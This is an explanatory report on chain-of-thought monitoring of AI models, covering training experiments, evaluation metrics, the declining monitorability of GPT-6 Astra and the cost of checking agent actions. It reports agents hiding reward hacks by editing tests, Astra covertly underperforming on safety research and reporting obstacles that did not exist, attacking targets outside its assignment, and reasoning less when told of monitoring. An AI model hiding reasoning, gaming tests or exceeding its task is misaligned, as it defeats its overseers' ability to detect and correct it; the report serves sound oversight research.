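The agent trained without the extra condition cheated more as training went on, but wrote openly about it, and halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. The agent trained with the condition solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often. However, it still cheated at a considerable rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In OpenAI's published example, the agent writes at length about how a counter in the program might be going wrong, then removes the test's check on that counter and leaves a comment about "adjusting expectation".

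Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only as a filter. The agent writes a solution, the monitor reads the reasoning, and if the monitor flags it, the agent tries again, for up to 32 attempts. This doesn't change the training reward, but a single task can take up to 32 times as much computing. Early in training, the agent under pressure solved more tasks honestly than the filtered ordinary agent, and its hacks got past the monitor no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the pressured agent's rate of accepted hacks began to climb quickly, while the ordinary agent's stayed low. By the middle of training, the ordinary agent often couldn't produce a solution the monitor would accept within 32 attempts.

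Ideally, a developer would apply the pressure and stop just before the model starts hiding its cheating. Baker and colleagues could see when that happened because they had built tasks in which they could measure cheating without the monitor. A developer training a model on many kinds of work usually has no such measurement, and can't tell from the monitor's reports alone whether an agent has stopped cheating or only stopped writing about it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the chain of thought out of the reward and accepting a slightly less capable model. The term "monitorability tax" originally referred to this lost capability, although they also counted higher computing costs as a possible part of it.

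Hiding a hack would often be harder in practice than it was in this experiment. A monitor that also saw the agent's actions would have had a good chance of noticing an edited test. More complex hacks may also be hard to carry out without written reasoning, though Baker and colleagues expect this obstacle to shrink as models improve.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) later supported this warning. It reports that rewarding a monitor's approval made reasoning more misleading in all three of its training environments. In two of them, mathematics problems and formal proofs, the reasoning became harder to monitor even when the reward depended only on the task. Keeping the monitor out of the reward may therefore be necessary but not enough.

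The same paper tested a further reward for *I(O; Z | X)*, the mutual information between the output *O* and the reasoning *Z* given the task *X*. This quantity measures how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output beyond what the task already does. Reasoning unrelated to the output would score low. With this reward added, monitorability was maintained, and hacking disappeared or never arose in two environments and fell substantially in the third. If the method worked on large commercial models, a developer could get some of the training gain while keeping the monitor useful, but the evidence so far comes from a few experimental settings.

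*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) shows that a low monitor reading proves little about whether a model is hacking. Its training runs differed only in their random starting point. Some ended with little hacking and others with almost nothing but hacking, and the monitor gave the same low reading for both.

### Keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought

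In large training runs, the score often comes from a grader, a language model that rates the agent's output. If the grader can see the chain of thought, even by accident, the agent may learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought, but reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had happened in training for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. A new automated system found the problem in past training runs. OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

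Anthropic has accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed about 8% of them during the training of Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier fault had already exposed a smaller number for Opus 4.6. Keeping chains of thought away from the reward is a simple rule, but following it takes engineering work and continual checking.

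Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, saw an early draft of OpenAI's findings and published its assessment in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI's main evidence was that graders gave much the same scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and that the models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly steady over the affected part of training. Redwood largely agreed with OpenAI's conclusion, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

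Redwood Research described a case that neither measurement would detect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that in one in 1,000 of those, or 15 in every million training runs, the model wrote that it wanted power for itself, and the grader marked it down only then. The model could learn to leave out such remarks while its reasoning on every other subject stayed as readable as before. Redwood Research thought this kind of effect unlikely, at perhaps 3%, and expected that a monitor would still catch such a model if it tried to do damage. But the developer would have lost an early sign that the model had goals it shouldn't have.

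A grader is also not the only way for pressure to reach the reasoning. Baker and colleagues list several others:

- A company that shows the chain of thought to customers has to make it comply with its content rules. OpenAI suggests having a separate model write a summary for customers, so that the original can stay as it is.
- Penalising long reasoning saves money, but may push more of the work into the model's activations, where a monitor can't read it.
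- When engineers fix only the loopholes that the monitor reports, the hacks that remain are the ones the monitor can't see, and training may gradually favour them.

Redwood adds that training on a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning, and that new models learn partly from text written by older ones, including any bad habits in it. It suspects either could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

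### How OpenAI measures monitorability

A developer can't decide how much to give up for monitorability without a way to measure it. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a suite of 13 evaluations of three kinds, with 24 test environments in total.

In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For instance, they might give a model a multiple-choice question many times, then repeat this with a note that an expert favours answer B. If the model picks B much more often with the note, the note had an effect, and the monitor should find signs of it in the reasoning.

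A process test uses a task with only a few possible solutions. For example, a mathematics problem may be solvable only with certain theorems, which human experts list in advance. If the model gets the right answer, it presumably used one of them, and the monitor has to work out which steps it took.

In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something that researchers can establish from the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated. In one set of tasks, the agent writes programs under limits that are meant to be impossible to meet, so an agent that passes all the tests must have tampered with something. The monitor bases its prediction on the agent's reasoning, actions or both.

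OpenAI sums up each result in a score called g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) writes it, the score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags every run or none scores 0. A monitor that flags a random share *p* of all runs scores *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. A monitor that scores 0.25 may therefore have gained no useful information from what it read.

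A more familiar score, F1, combines the share of bad cases caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are right (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls as bad behaviour becomes rarer, so F1 changes even if the monitor stays the same. The table applies the 80% and 5% rates above to three invented groups of runs.

| Share of runs that are bad | Alarms that are right | F1 | g-mean² |
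|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 25% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 0.2% | 3% | 0.06 | 0.76 |

Comparing models by F1 would make a model look hard to monitor just because it rarely misbehaved. F1 can also be high for a useless monitor. If 90% of runs are bad, a monitor that flags every run has an F1 of 0.95 and a g-mean² of 0.

A company that has to deal with the alarms needs to know what share of them are real (the precision), which g-mean² doesn't show. The score also treats both kinds of error alike. A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones scores 0.76, and so does one that catches 95% and wrongly flags 20%, even though it raises four times as many false alarms.

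Reading the chain of thought helped monitors in almost every setting OpenAI tested, and it helped more when the monitor could spend longer on the case. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same advantage in small looped models, an unusual design that passes text through the same layers several times before writing each token. A monitor that saw only the actions of these models scored much lower than one that saw only the reasoning or one that saw everything.

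Most of the advanced models OpenAI tested were fairly monitorable, but results varied by subject. Scores were very low on a test of whether the reasoning reveals sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. A model can therefore score well on average even if its reasoning hardly reveals one kind of behaviour.

### Running a smaller model for longer

Models that reason longer tend to be easier to monitor, because they write down more of their work. A larger model does more computation per token, so it may be able to do in its activations what a smaller model has to write out. If two models of different sizes are equally good at a task, the smaller one should therefore be easier to monitor.

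To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models, using about 100 times as much computing for the largest model's initial training on text as for the smallest's. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before answering, and compared monitorability at equal ability. They measured ability as the average success rate on three standard tests, one each for science, mathematics and programming.

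OpenAI found that a developer planning to run a large model at low effort could often match its ability with a smaller, more monitorable model at higher effort. The extra computing this takes is the monitorability tax in its later sense. The developer could instead have spent that computing on letting the large model reason for longer, which would have made it somewhat more capable. OpenAI also views the exchange as a loss of this added ability, which it describes as small compared with the gain in monitorability.

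The numbers in the next table are invented, but they show how the two ways of counting are related. The compute needed to write an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| | Large model, low effort | Large model, more effort | Small model, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion | 20 billion |
| Reasoning tokens per task | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
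| Computing (first column = 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tasks solved | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| g-mean² | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

For a company that would otherwise use the cheapest model for the job (first column), the small model solves as many tasks but costs twice as much to run. For a company with a fixed computing budget (second column), it costs the same and solves 3 percentage points fewer tasks.

Customers may also have to wait longer. If the large model writes 50 tokens a second and the small one 150, the reasoning takes 20 seconds in the first column and 67 in the third. OpenAI didn't account for waiting time, though it says this could matter to some developers.

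The result has other limitations. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the rest, possibly by chance. The tests of ability covered subjects the models had trained on, and a small model may fall further behind on unfamiliar work. The exchange also requires a smaller model that can do the job, and there may be none for work that needs the largest model at full effort.

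### Asking the agent afterwards

Developers can get more reasoning with less compute by asking for it after the model finishes the task. OpenAI kept the original task, reasoning and answer in the model's context and added a question about the property the monitor was checking for, such as whether the model had used the hint meaningfully or had done "something sketchy". The model reasoned again before replying, and the monitor read this new reasoning along with the original.

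The follow-up questions improved monitorability on average across the suite and four models (o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking), with the largest gains where the model's initial reasoning was brief. Asking the same question several times and giving the monitor all the new reasoning helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, which was less candid than the reasoning behind it.

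A reviewer could ask the agent that edited the currency test whether it had found the cause of the rounding error. The agent might repeat in its final message that everything was fixed, but mention the changed test in its new reasoning.

Asking the model follow-up questions adds no work for runs that nobody doubts, so a company could reserve it for the few that a monitor flags. It requires access to the model as well as the log, and it happens too late to prevent an action. OpenAI calls the results preliminary because it tried only a few forms of question. If developers began rewarding models for how they handle such questions, the follow-up reasoning could presumably be distorted in the same way as any other reasoning.

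### Does the reasoning have to be faithful?

Critics of this approach point out that a chain of thought may not be faithful, meaning it may not accurately represent how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's researchers reply that a monitor doesn't need a complete account. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its written reasoning is incomplete, but any monitor that knows the same fact can follow it.

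Baker and colleagues define this more exactly: reasoning *z* is faithful with respect to *v*, the property the monitor is trying to predict, if *z* contains all the information relevant to predicting *v*, even if it leaves out other things. The monitor may still fail because it can't understand the text, as when the reasoning is in French and the monitor can read only English. A successful prediction shows that the reasoning contained the information and the monitor could read it, but a failed prediction is harder to interpret because a better monitor might have succeeded.

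*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a language model to grade the reasoning directly. The grader scores legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several advanced models scored well on both. A developer can grade any existing chain of thought this way without building special tasks, but Emmons and colleagues say that it doesn't replace tests against a model that is trying to evade the monitor.

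The worry about faithfulness remains strongest when a model has a reason to hide something. A skipped multiplication step does no harm, but the agent that Baker and colleagues trained under pressure left out what the monitor was looking for. Good scores from models with nothing to hide are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had a reason to hide something.

### How far can the tests be trusted?

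The tests contain errors, particularly in the labels for which runs are "bad". In an intervention test, researchers can't know whether the hint caused any single answer, because the model might have chosen B anyway, so they can only compare rates. Suppose a model chooses B in 6 of 30 attempts without the hint and in 24 of 30 with it. The effect of the hint is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% of the B answers given with the hint are beyond what the no-hint rate would explain. The monitor gets full marks for this question if it detects the hint in at least 75% of the B answers given with the hint.

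With only 30 attempts on each side, a hint that does nothing will appear to raise the rate about half the time. OpenAI's original suite kept every question with an apparent positive effect, so it sometimes penalised a monitor for failing to notice an influence that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues introduced a stricter rule in April 2026:

1. Split the 30 attempts on each side at random into groups of 18 and 12.
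2. Use the 18 to decide whether the question counts. The effect must be more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone is likely to move it.
3. Calculate the monitor's score from the other 12, provided that they also show a positive effect.

If B rises from 4 to 14 of the 18 attempts, the effect is 0.56 and the threshold about 0.27, so the question stays in. If B rises only from 4 to 6, the effect is 0.11 and the threshold 0.29, so the question drops out. Selection and scoring need separate groups of attempts because a question that passes the threshold by luck would also score too high on the same attempts.

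The correction changed one of OpenAI's findings. In a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a large training run. Guan and colleagues concluded that the model had largely stopped sandbagging, so there was little for the monitor to detect. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 of training onwards, too few to report a score. A drawback of the rule is that different questions qualify for different models, so two models' scores on the same test may be based on different sets of questions.

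The other kinds of test have problems that this filter can't fix. The "impossible" coding limits require a solution many times shorter or faster than a reference solution. If the reference's writer cared more about clarity than length, a capable model may meet the limit honestly. The test will still count this as cheating and mark down a monitor that correctly finds nothing wrong. If the limit is absurdly small, the model may reasonably treat it as a typo and change it, which isn't clearly cheating either. In a process test, a model that finds a solution the experts didn't think of will appear to have hidden part of its reasoning.

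The tests also differ in how relevant they are to safety. Detecting that a model relied on a hint shows that its reasoning reveals an influence, but this is only indirect evidence that a monitor would catch sabotage. The outcome-property tests come closest to measuring that, but their labels are among the hardest to get right.

The measurements of this tradeoff come from models that are no longer the most advanced. The agent that Baker and colleagues monitored belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini, and the follow-up questions were put to models no newer than GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI has since published results from the suite for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but its comparison of large and small models dates from 2025. GPT-6 Astra seems to researchers to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), so the same amount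 of extra computing may yield less monitorability.

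## Do more capable models become harder to inspect?

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both say that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI had published mostly reassuring results as recently as March 2026. It believes that greater ability is itself the cause. If so, developers will have to give up more with each generation to keep models open to inspection. They could avoid some of the decline in monitorability if particular design or training choices are to blame instead.

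### Two warning signs

A model may write down its reasoning because it couldn't do the task otherwise, or because it tends to do so even when it doesn't have to. Similarly, a person usually needs paper to multiply two four-digit numbers, and a colleague can check the working. The person can multiply 12 × 3 without paper, so the colleague sees the working only if the person happens to write it down. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) distinguishes these two sources of monitorability, and researchers have a warning sign for each.

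One relevant measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning, often called its no-CoT (no chain of thought) capability. Researchers have the model answer immediately and express each problem's difficulty as the time a skilled person would need to solve it. If a model can do work in its activations that would take a skilled person ten minutes, the log may contain only the result.

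The other is controllability, or how well a model can alter its reasoning text on request. For example, researchers might ask a model to solve a chemistry problem without using the word "acid" in its reasoning. A model that can do this might also be able to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

Neither quantity measures monitorability directly. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out every step, and one that can follow instructions about its reasoning may have nothing to hide. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether higher controllability goes with lower monitorability. The kind of control seems to matter. In an experiment the paper cites, models trained on documents about monitoring began to obscure their reasoning. A model's earlier ability to begin each sentence with a set phrase predicted this, but its earlier ability to switch between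 capital and small letters did not. That may be because changing the case of letters removes no information.

Monitorability can also fall while both warning signs stay low. Rewarding a model for clean-looking reasoning could cause this, as in OpenAI's 2025 experiments.

### The reassuring results of March 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of controllability with over 13,000 tasks. Each task takes a problem from an existing test in a subject such as science or programming and adds one instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to avoid certain keywords, write only in lowercase or add a given word to the end of every sentence. Its score is the share of its reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

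The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They had usually understood the instruction, because many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised its score only slightly. The researchers also used a program to search for prompts that would increase compliance, but the prompts it found worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

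Larger models scored somewhat higher, though the advantage levelled off. Longer reasoning lowered the scores, perhaps partly because it gives a model more chances to slip. If a model follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences and a single slip counts as failure, it succeeds in about 60% of texts with 50 sentences (0.99⁵⁰) but in fewer than 1% of texts with 500. Reinforcement learning also seemed to lower scores. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics.

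OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It said it didn't know why controllability scores were so low or whether they would stay low, and it promised to publish them for future models as an early warning.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The warning came within six months. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, the company acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these scores from Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanied the release:

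| Model | Instructions about reasoning followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The scores cover only reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, or very roughly 550 to 950 words. Without a length limit, a model that wrote less would look more controllable. The March scores may not be directly comparable, because length affects scores so strongly, but an increase from 1.7% to 60.9% is too large to dismiss as an effect of how it was measured.

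Astra also sometimes wrote far fewer reasoning tokens after researchers told it that they were monitoring its chain of thought, according to Financial Express. Developers who tell a model about a monitor could therefore leave the monitor with less reasoning to read.

When researchers instruct models to avoid detection, recent models succeed more often than earlier ones. OpenAI found this with Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports the same of the version that followed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These tests don't measure how often models would avoid detection unprompted.

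OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, a technique called steganography. If a model can't disguise its reasoning, it has to do without written reasoning to hide something from a monitor, so OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research, according to an OpenAI report that Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Nobody had instructed it to hide this, but in most of these sessions its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment (conduct that departs from what the developer intended).

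The researchers then gave Astra matching programming tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety versions and about 16% in the capabilities versions. The difference doesn't prove deliberate sabotage. Marcus Williams, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests that the model may consider such tasks dubious but avoid refusing openly. Its reasoning sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt, but a monitor looking for an explicit decision to underperform would usually have found none.

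### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

Two days before Astra's release, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built it with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) gives the background to this concern about "neuralese", an informal name for reasoning that a model carries forward as vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words.

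An ordinary language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its next token, because the text passes through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the one below. To compute for longer, the model has to write something down and read it back, as a person does with long division on a notepad. Much of what the model has computed is lost when it writes a token, because it has to reduce a long list of numbers to that single token.

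A choice among 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers has room for 64,000 bits. A model could not use all of that room, but it could pass on far more than one word, such as several half-finished lines of thought at once. Feeding vectors back into the model might therefore let it reason in fewer steps. But developers also have reasons to stay with text. People have written vast amounts of it for models to learn from, and a training program can process all the words of an existing text at the same time, whereas it must compute vectors in order because each depends on the one before it.

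Opaque serial depth measures how much thinking a design allows between one readable piece of text and the next. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps, each depending on the last, that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. The following approximations count each layer as one step, though a stricter count would break layers into smaller operations. Here *L* is the number of layers, *R* the number of times a model repeats them before writing a token, and *T* the number of vectors it feeds back before it writes anything:

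- ordinary model: opaque serial depth ≈ *L*
- looped model: ≈ *L* × *R*
- model that feeds vectors back to itself: ≈ *L* × *T*

For a model with 60 layers, the results might look like this:

| Design | Longest chain of steps without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 1,000 reasoning tokens | 60 |
| Looped model, four passes per token, 1,000 reasoning tokens | 240 |
| Model that feeds back 1,000 vectors | 60,000 |

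The ordinary model performs up to 60,000 steps in sequence over its 1,000 tokens, but it has to write a token after every 60. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore argues that long chains of reasoning must pass through the text. Looping multiplies the number of unseen steps between tokens by a fixed factor, while feeding back vectors instead of tokens removes the limit on unseen steps.

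Developers can calculate opaque serial depth from a design before training, so it is useful for comparing architectures. But it gives only an upper limit. Two models with the same depth may differ greatly in how much useful reasoning they do within it, and a model may write tokens from which a reader learns nothing.

Whether looping explains Astra's lower monitorability is disputed. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treats the looped design as a rumour and questions whether it is related to hidden reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI does use "recurrent depth", another name for looping, but that OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to greater capability. The company also denies having put direct pressure on the chain of thought. The post objects that OpenAI overlooked another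 possible cause, that Astra's training text may now contain many descriptions of AI companies reading chains of thought.

A more capable model could be harder to monitor even if it isn't hiding anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* notes that a better model may make fewer mistakes and so need less text to recover from them. Its reasoning would then be shorter, which would give a monitor less to read.

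### What OpenAI found when it looked at training

OpenAI examined these causes separately in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026). Better text prediction and some architecture changes made models better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both quantities imperfect proxies, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

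The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p_i* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p₁* + log *p₂* + … + log *p_N*)

Lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that made striking progress in mathematics. If these figures also use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

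Learning to predict text better probably also makes a model better at reasoning silently, because written text leaves out many intermediate steps. A textbook may state a problem and give the answer in the next line. To predict that answer well, a model has to do the calculation in its activations. Developers can hardly avoid improving this skill, since the same training makes models better at almost everything else.

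The finding about architecture complicates OpenAI's September explanation. Even if capability was the main cause in Astra's case, a design that lets models do more without writing could also make them harder to monitor. Инк, a Russian business magazine, attributes the decline partly to the wish to save computing. That part is a choice, because a developer could pay for longer reasoning.

In March, reinforcement learning appeared to lower controllability. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* describes the November result as an increase in controllability during the reinforcement learning of Astra-class models. The model whose score fell in March was small and trained only on mathematics. Commercial models are trained on many kinds of work, and perhaps the habit of following instructions carries over from their answers into their reasoning. Whatever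 the cause, the March result was a poor predictor of what would happen in larger models.

Controllability can pass from one model to another through model-generated text. Developers often train a "student" model on reasoning written by a stronger "teacher". In OpenAI's study, students of a more controllable teacher became more controllable. A company could therefore introduce this problem by choosing a different teacher, without changing its own reinforcement learning.

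Training a model for something harmless can also make it harder to monitor. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* reports that models' reasoning became less revealing after they were taught a persona, even though the training included no examples of concealment or of evading a monitor. Prompts that asked for transparency could make the reasoning more revealing.

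If models of every size learn to do more work without writing it down, replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer may become less attractive, because the smaller model will also write down less unless it needs to.

### The AI Security Institute's evidence

AISI had expected some of this. For its May 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and drew on published research and the institute's own analysis. They examined how well current oversight methods would work as models improve, and described how those methods were likely to weaken without effective intervention.

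Writing more personally on LessWrong, Jordan Taylor, the report's first author, thought oversight at the time was "pretty decent". He thought people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something bad, either from their reasoning or because the systems admitted it. When researchers built models with hidden goals, other researchers could usually find those goals by studying the activations or by writing the first words of an answer and letting the model continue. But he suspected this was still "easy-mode". He expected models to get better at subverting oversight and at recognising their situation, and their tasks to become harder for people to understand.

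The institute returned to the subject on 2 December with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which used tests of models before release to track the properties that make monitoring possible. The study found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. The institute tests models from several companies, so its results are harder to attribute to a peculiarity of OpenAI's training. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

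凤凰网科技 reports that Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the model itself answers much faster.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a somewhat lower, independent estimate of the length of task at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. Its range runs from eight minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The range is so wide partly because Astra got every question right in some sets, which shows only that its limit lies somewhere above them. Leaving out those sets gave an estimate of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low, according to the paper, because it discards the evidence of Astra's best performance.

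AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

The December study raises a separate problem for pre-release tests, which is that models may suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. These remarks at least let a reviewer see that the model suspects a test. A model that had the same suspicion but didn't write it down would be harder to judge.

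### Fewer alarms, but from a model that reveals less

Monitorability doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves, and there is evidence that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task.

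However, a lower number of flags can result from either a real improvement or a less effective monitor. The invented numbers below, which ignore false alarms, show how each could produce the same count.

| | Sol | Astra, if it misbehaves less | Astra, if the monitor misses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Share the monitor catches | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Flags | 180 | 90 | 90 |

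OpenAI's other tests make it less likely that the second explanation accounts for the whole difference, particularly where researchers can judge the model by its actions. AISI's tests of cybersecurity agents suggest the opposite. In simulations with no access to real systems, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express. These attacks became much less frequent when the instructions stated what was off limits. Astra often acknowledged the limits of the task in its reasoning and then exceeded them, so its chain of thought was still informative in these cases.

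The best argument for continuing to read chains of thought is that serious harm tends to require long planning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* predicts that a model would have to reason at length to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, for example. This protection lasts as long as the hardest task a model can do without writing out its reasoning is easier than the easiest task that could do serious damage. An increase from six to 40 minutes in the length of tasks a model can do this way narrows the gap, but the figures come from competition mathematics and don't show how much sabotage a model could plan in its activations. A model also can't plan all of a long agent task at the start, because some information, such as error messages, arrives only along the way.

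Observers disagree about how useful chain-of-thought monitoring will remain. Mowshowitz expects monitoring of OpenAI's chains of thought to lose most of its value where it matters, if it hasn't already. AISI considers monitors still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Yet the company has extended its monitors to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

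The warning signs are also less closely linked to actual evasion than the scores suggest. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's November tests, models with better control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading monitors.

Developers may be able to restore some of the lost monitorability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an additional training stage that uses neither a monitor's verdicts nor labels for good and bad behaviour, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it through pressure from a monitor or through training that compressed their reasoning. In models that hadn't lost monitorability, it made behaviour easier to predict on three safety tests, for both monitors that read the chain of thought and probes that read activations.

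## What does it cost to slow an agent down so that its actions can be checked?

A monitor can prevent damage only if it finishes its check before the agent acts. Developers can make the agent wait for each check (blocking review) or check the log after the agent has acted (after-the-fact review). They can also combine the two and stop the agent only before actions that are risky or hard to undo. An automatic check usually adds seconds or minutes to a run. Approval by a person can add hours, and the evidence suggests that people who approve one action after another notice few of the dangerous ones.

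### The delay in a run of 200 actions

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, one every 10 seconds, and finishes in about 33 minutes. If *n* is the number of calls, *f* the share that someone or something checks, and *t* the time per check, blocking review adds

delay = *n* × *f* × *t*

In this invented example, an automatic check takes 2 seconds and a person takes 3 minutes to approve a call.

| Arrangement | Time added to the run | When a check could reveal a harmful call |
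|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of every call | 6 min 40 s | Before it runs |
| Automatic check of 5% of calls | 20 s | Before it runs, if it is among the 10 checked |
| Log read 30 minutes after the run | None | 30 to 63 minutes after it ran |
| Person approves every call | 10 hours | Before it runs |
| Person approves 5% of calls | 30 min | Before it runs, if it is among the 10 checked |
| Automatic check of every call, person decides on the 2 it flags | 12 min 40 s | Before it runs |

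If reviewers check an agent's actions only after it finishes, an agent that deletes a customer database with its 20th call will make another 180 calls, and an hour will pass, before anyone looks. How much harm the delay does depends on what the agent can access. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file from a code repository, but nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

Checking 5% of an agent's calls adds little delay, but how well it works depends on which calls are checked. If a run contains one harmful call, a random 5% sample would include it only one time in 20. A rule that selects risky calls does better, as long as whoever wrote the rule anticipated the danger.

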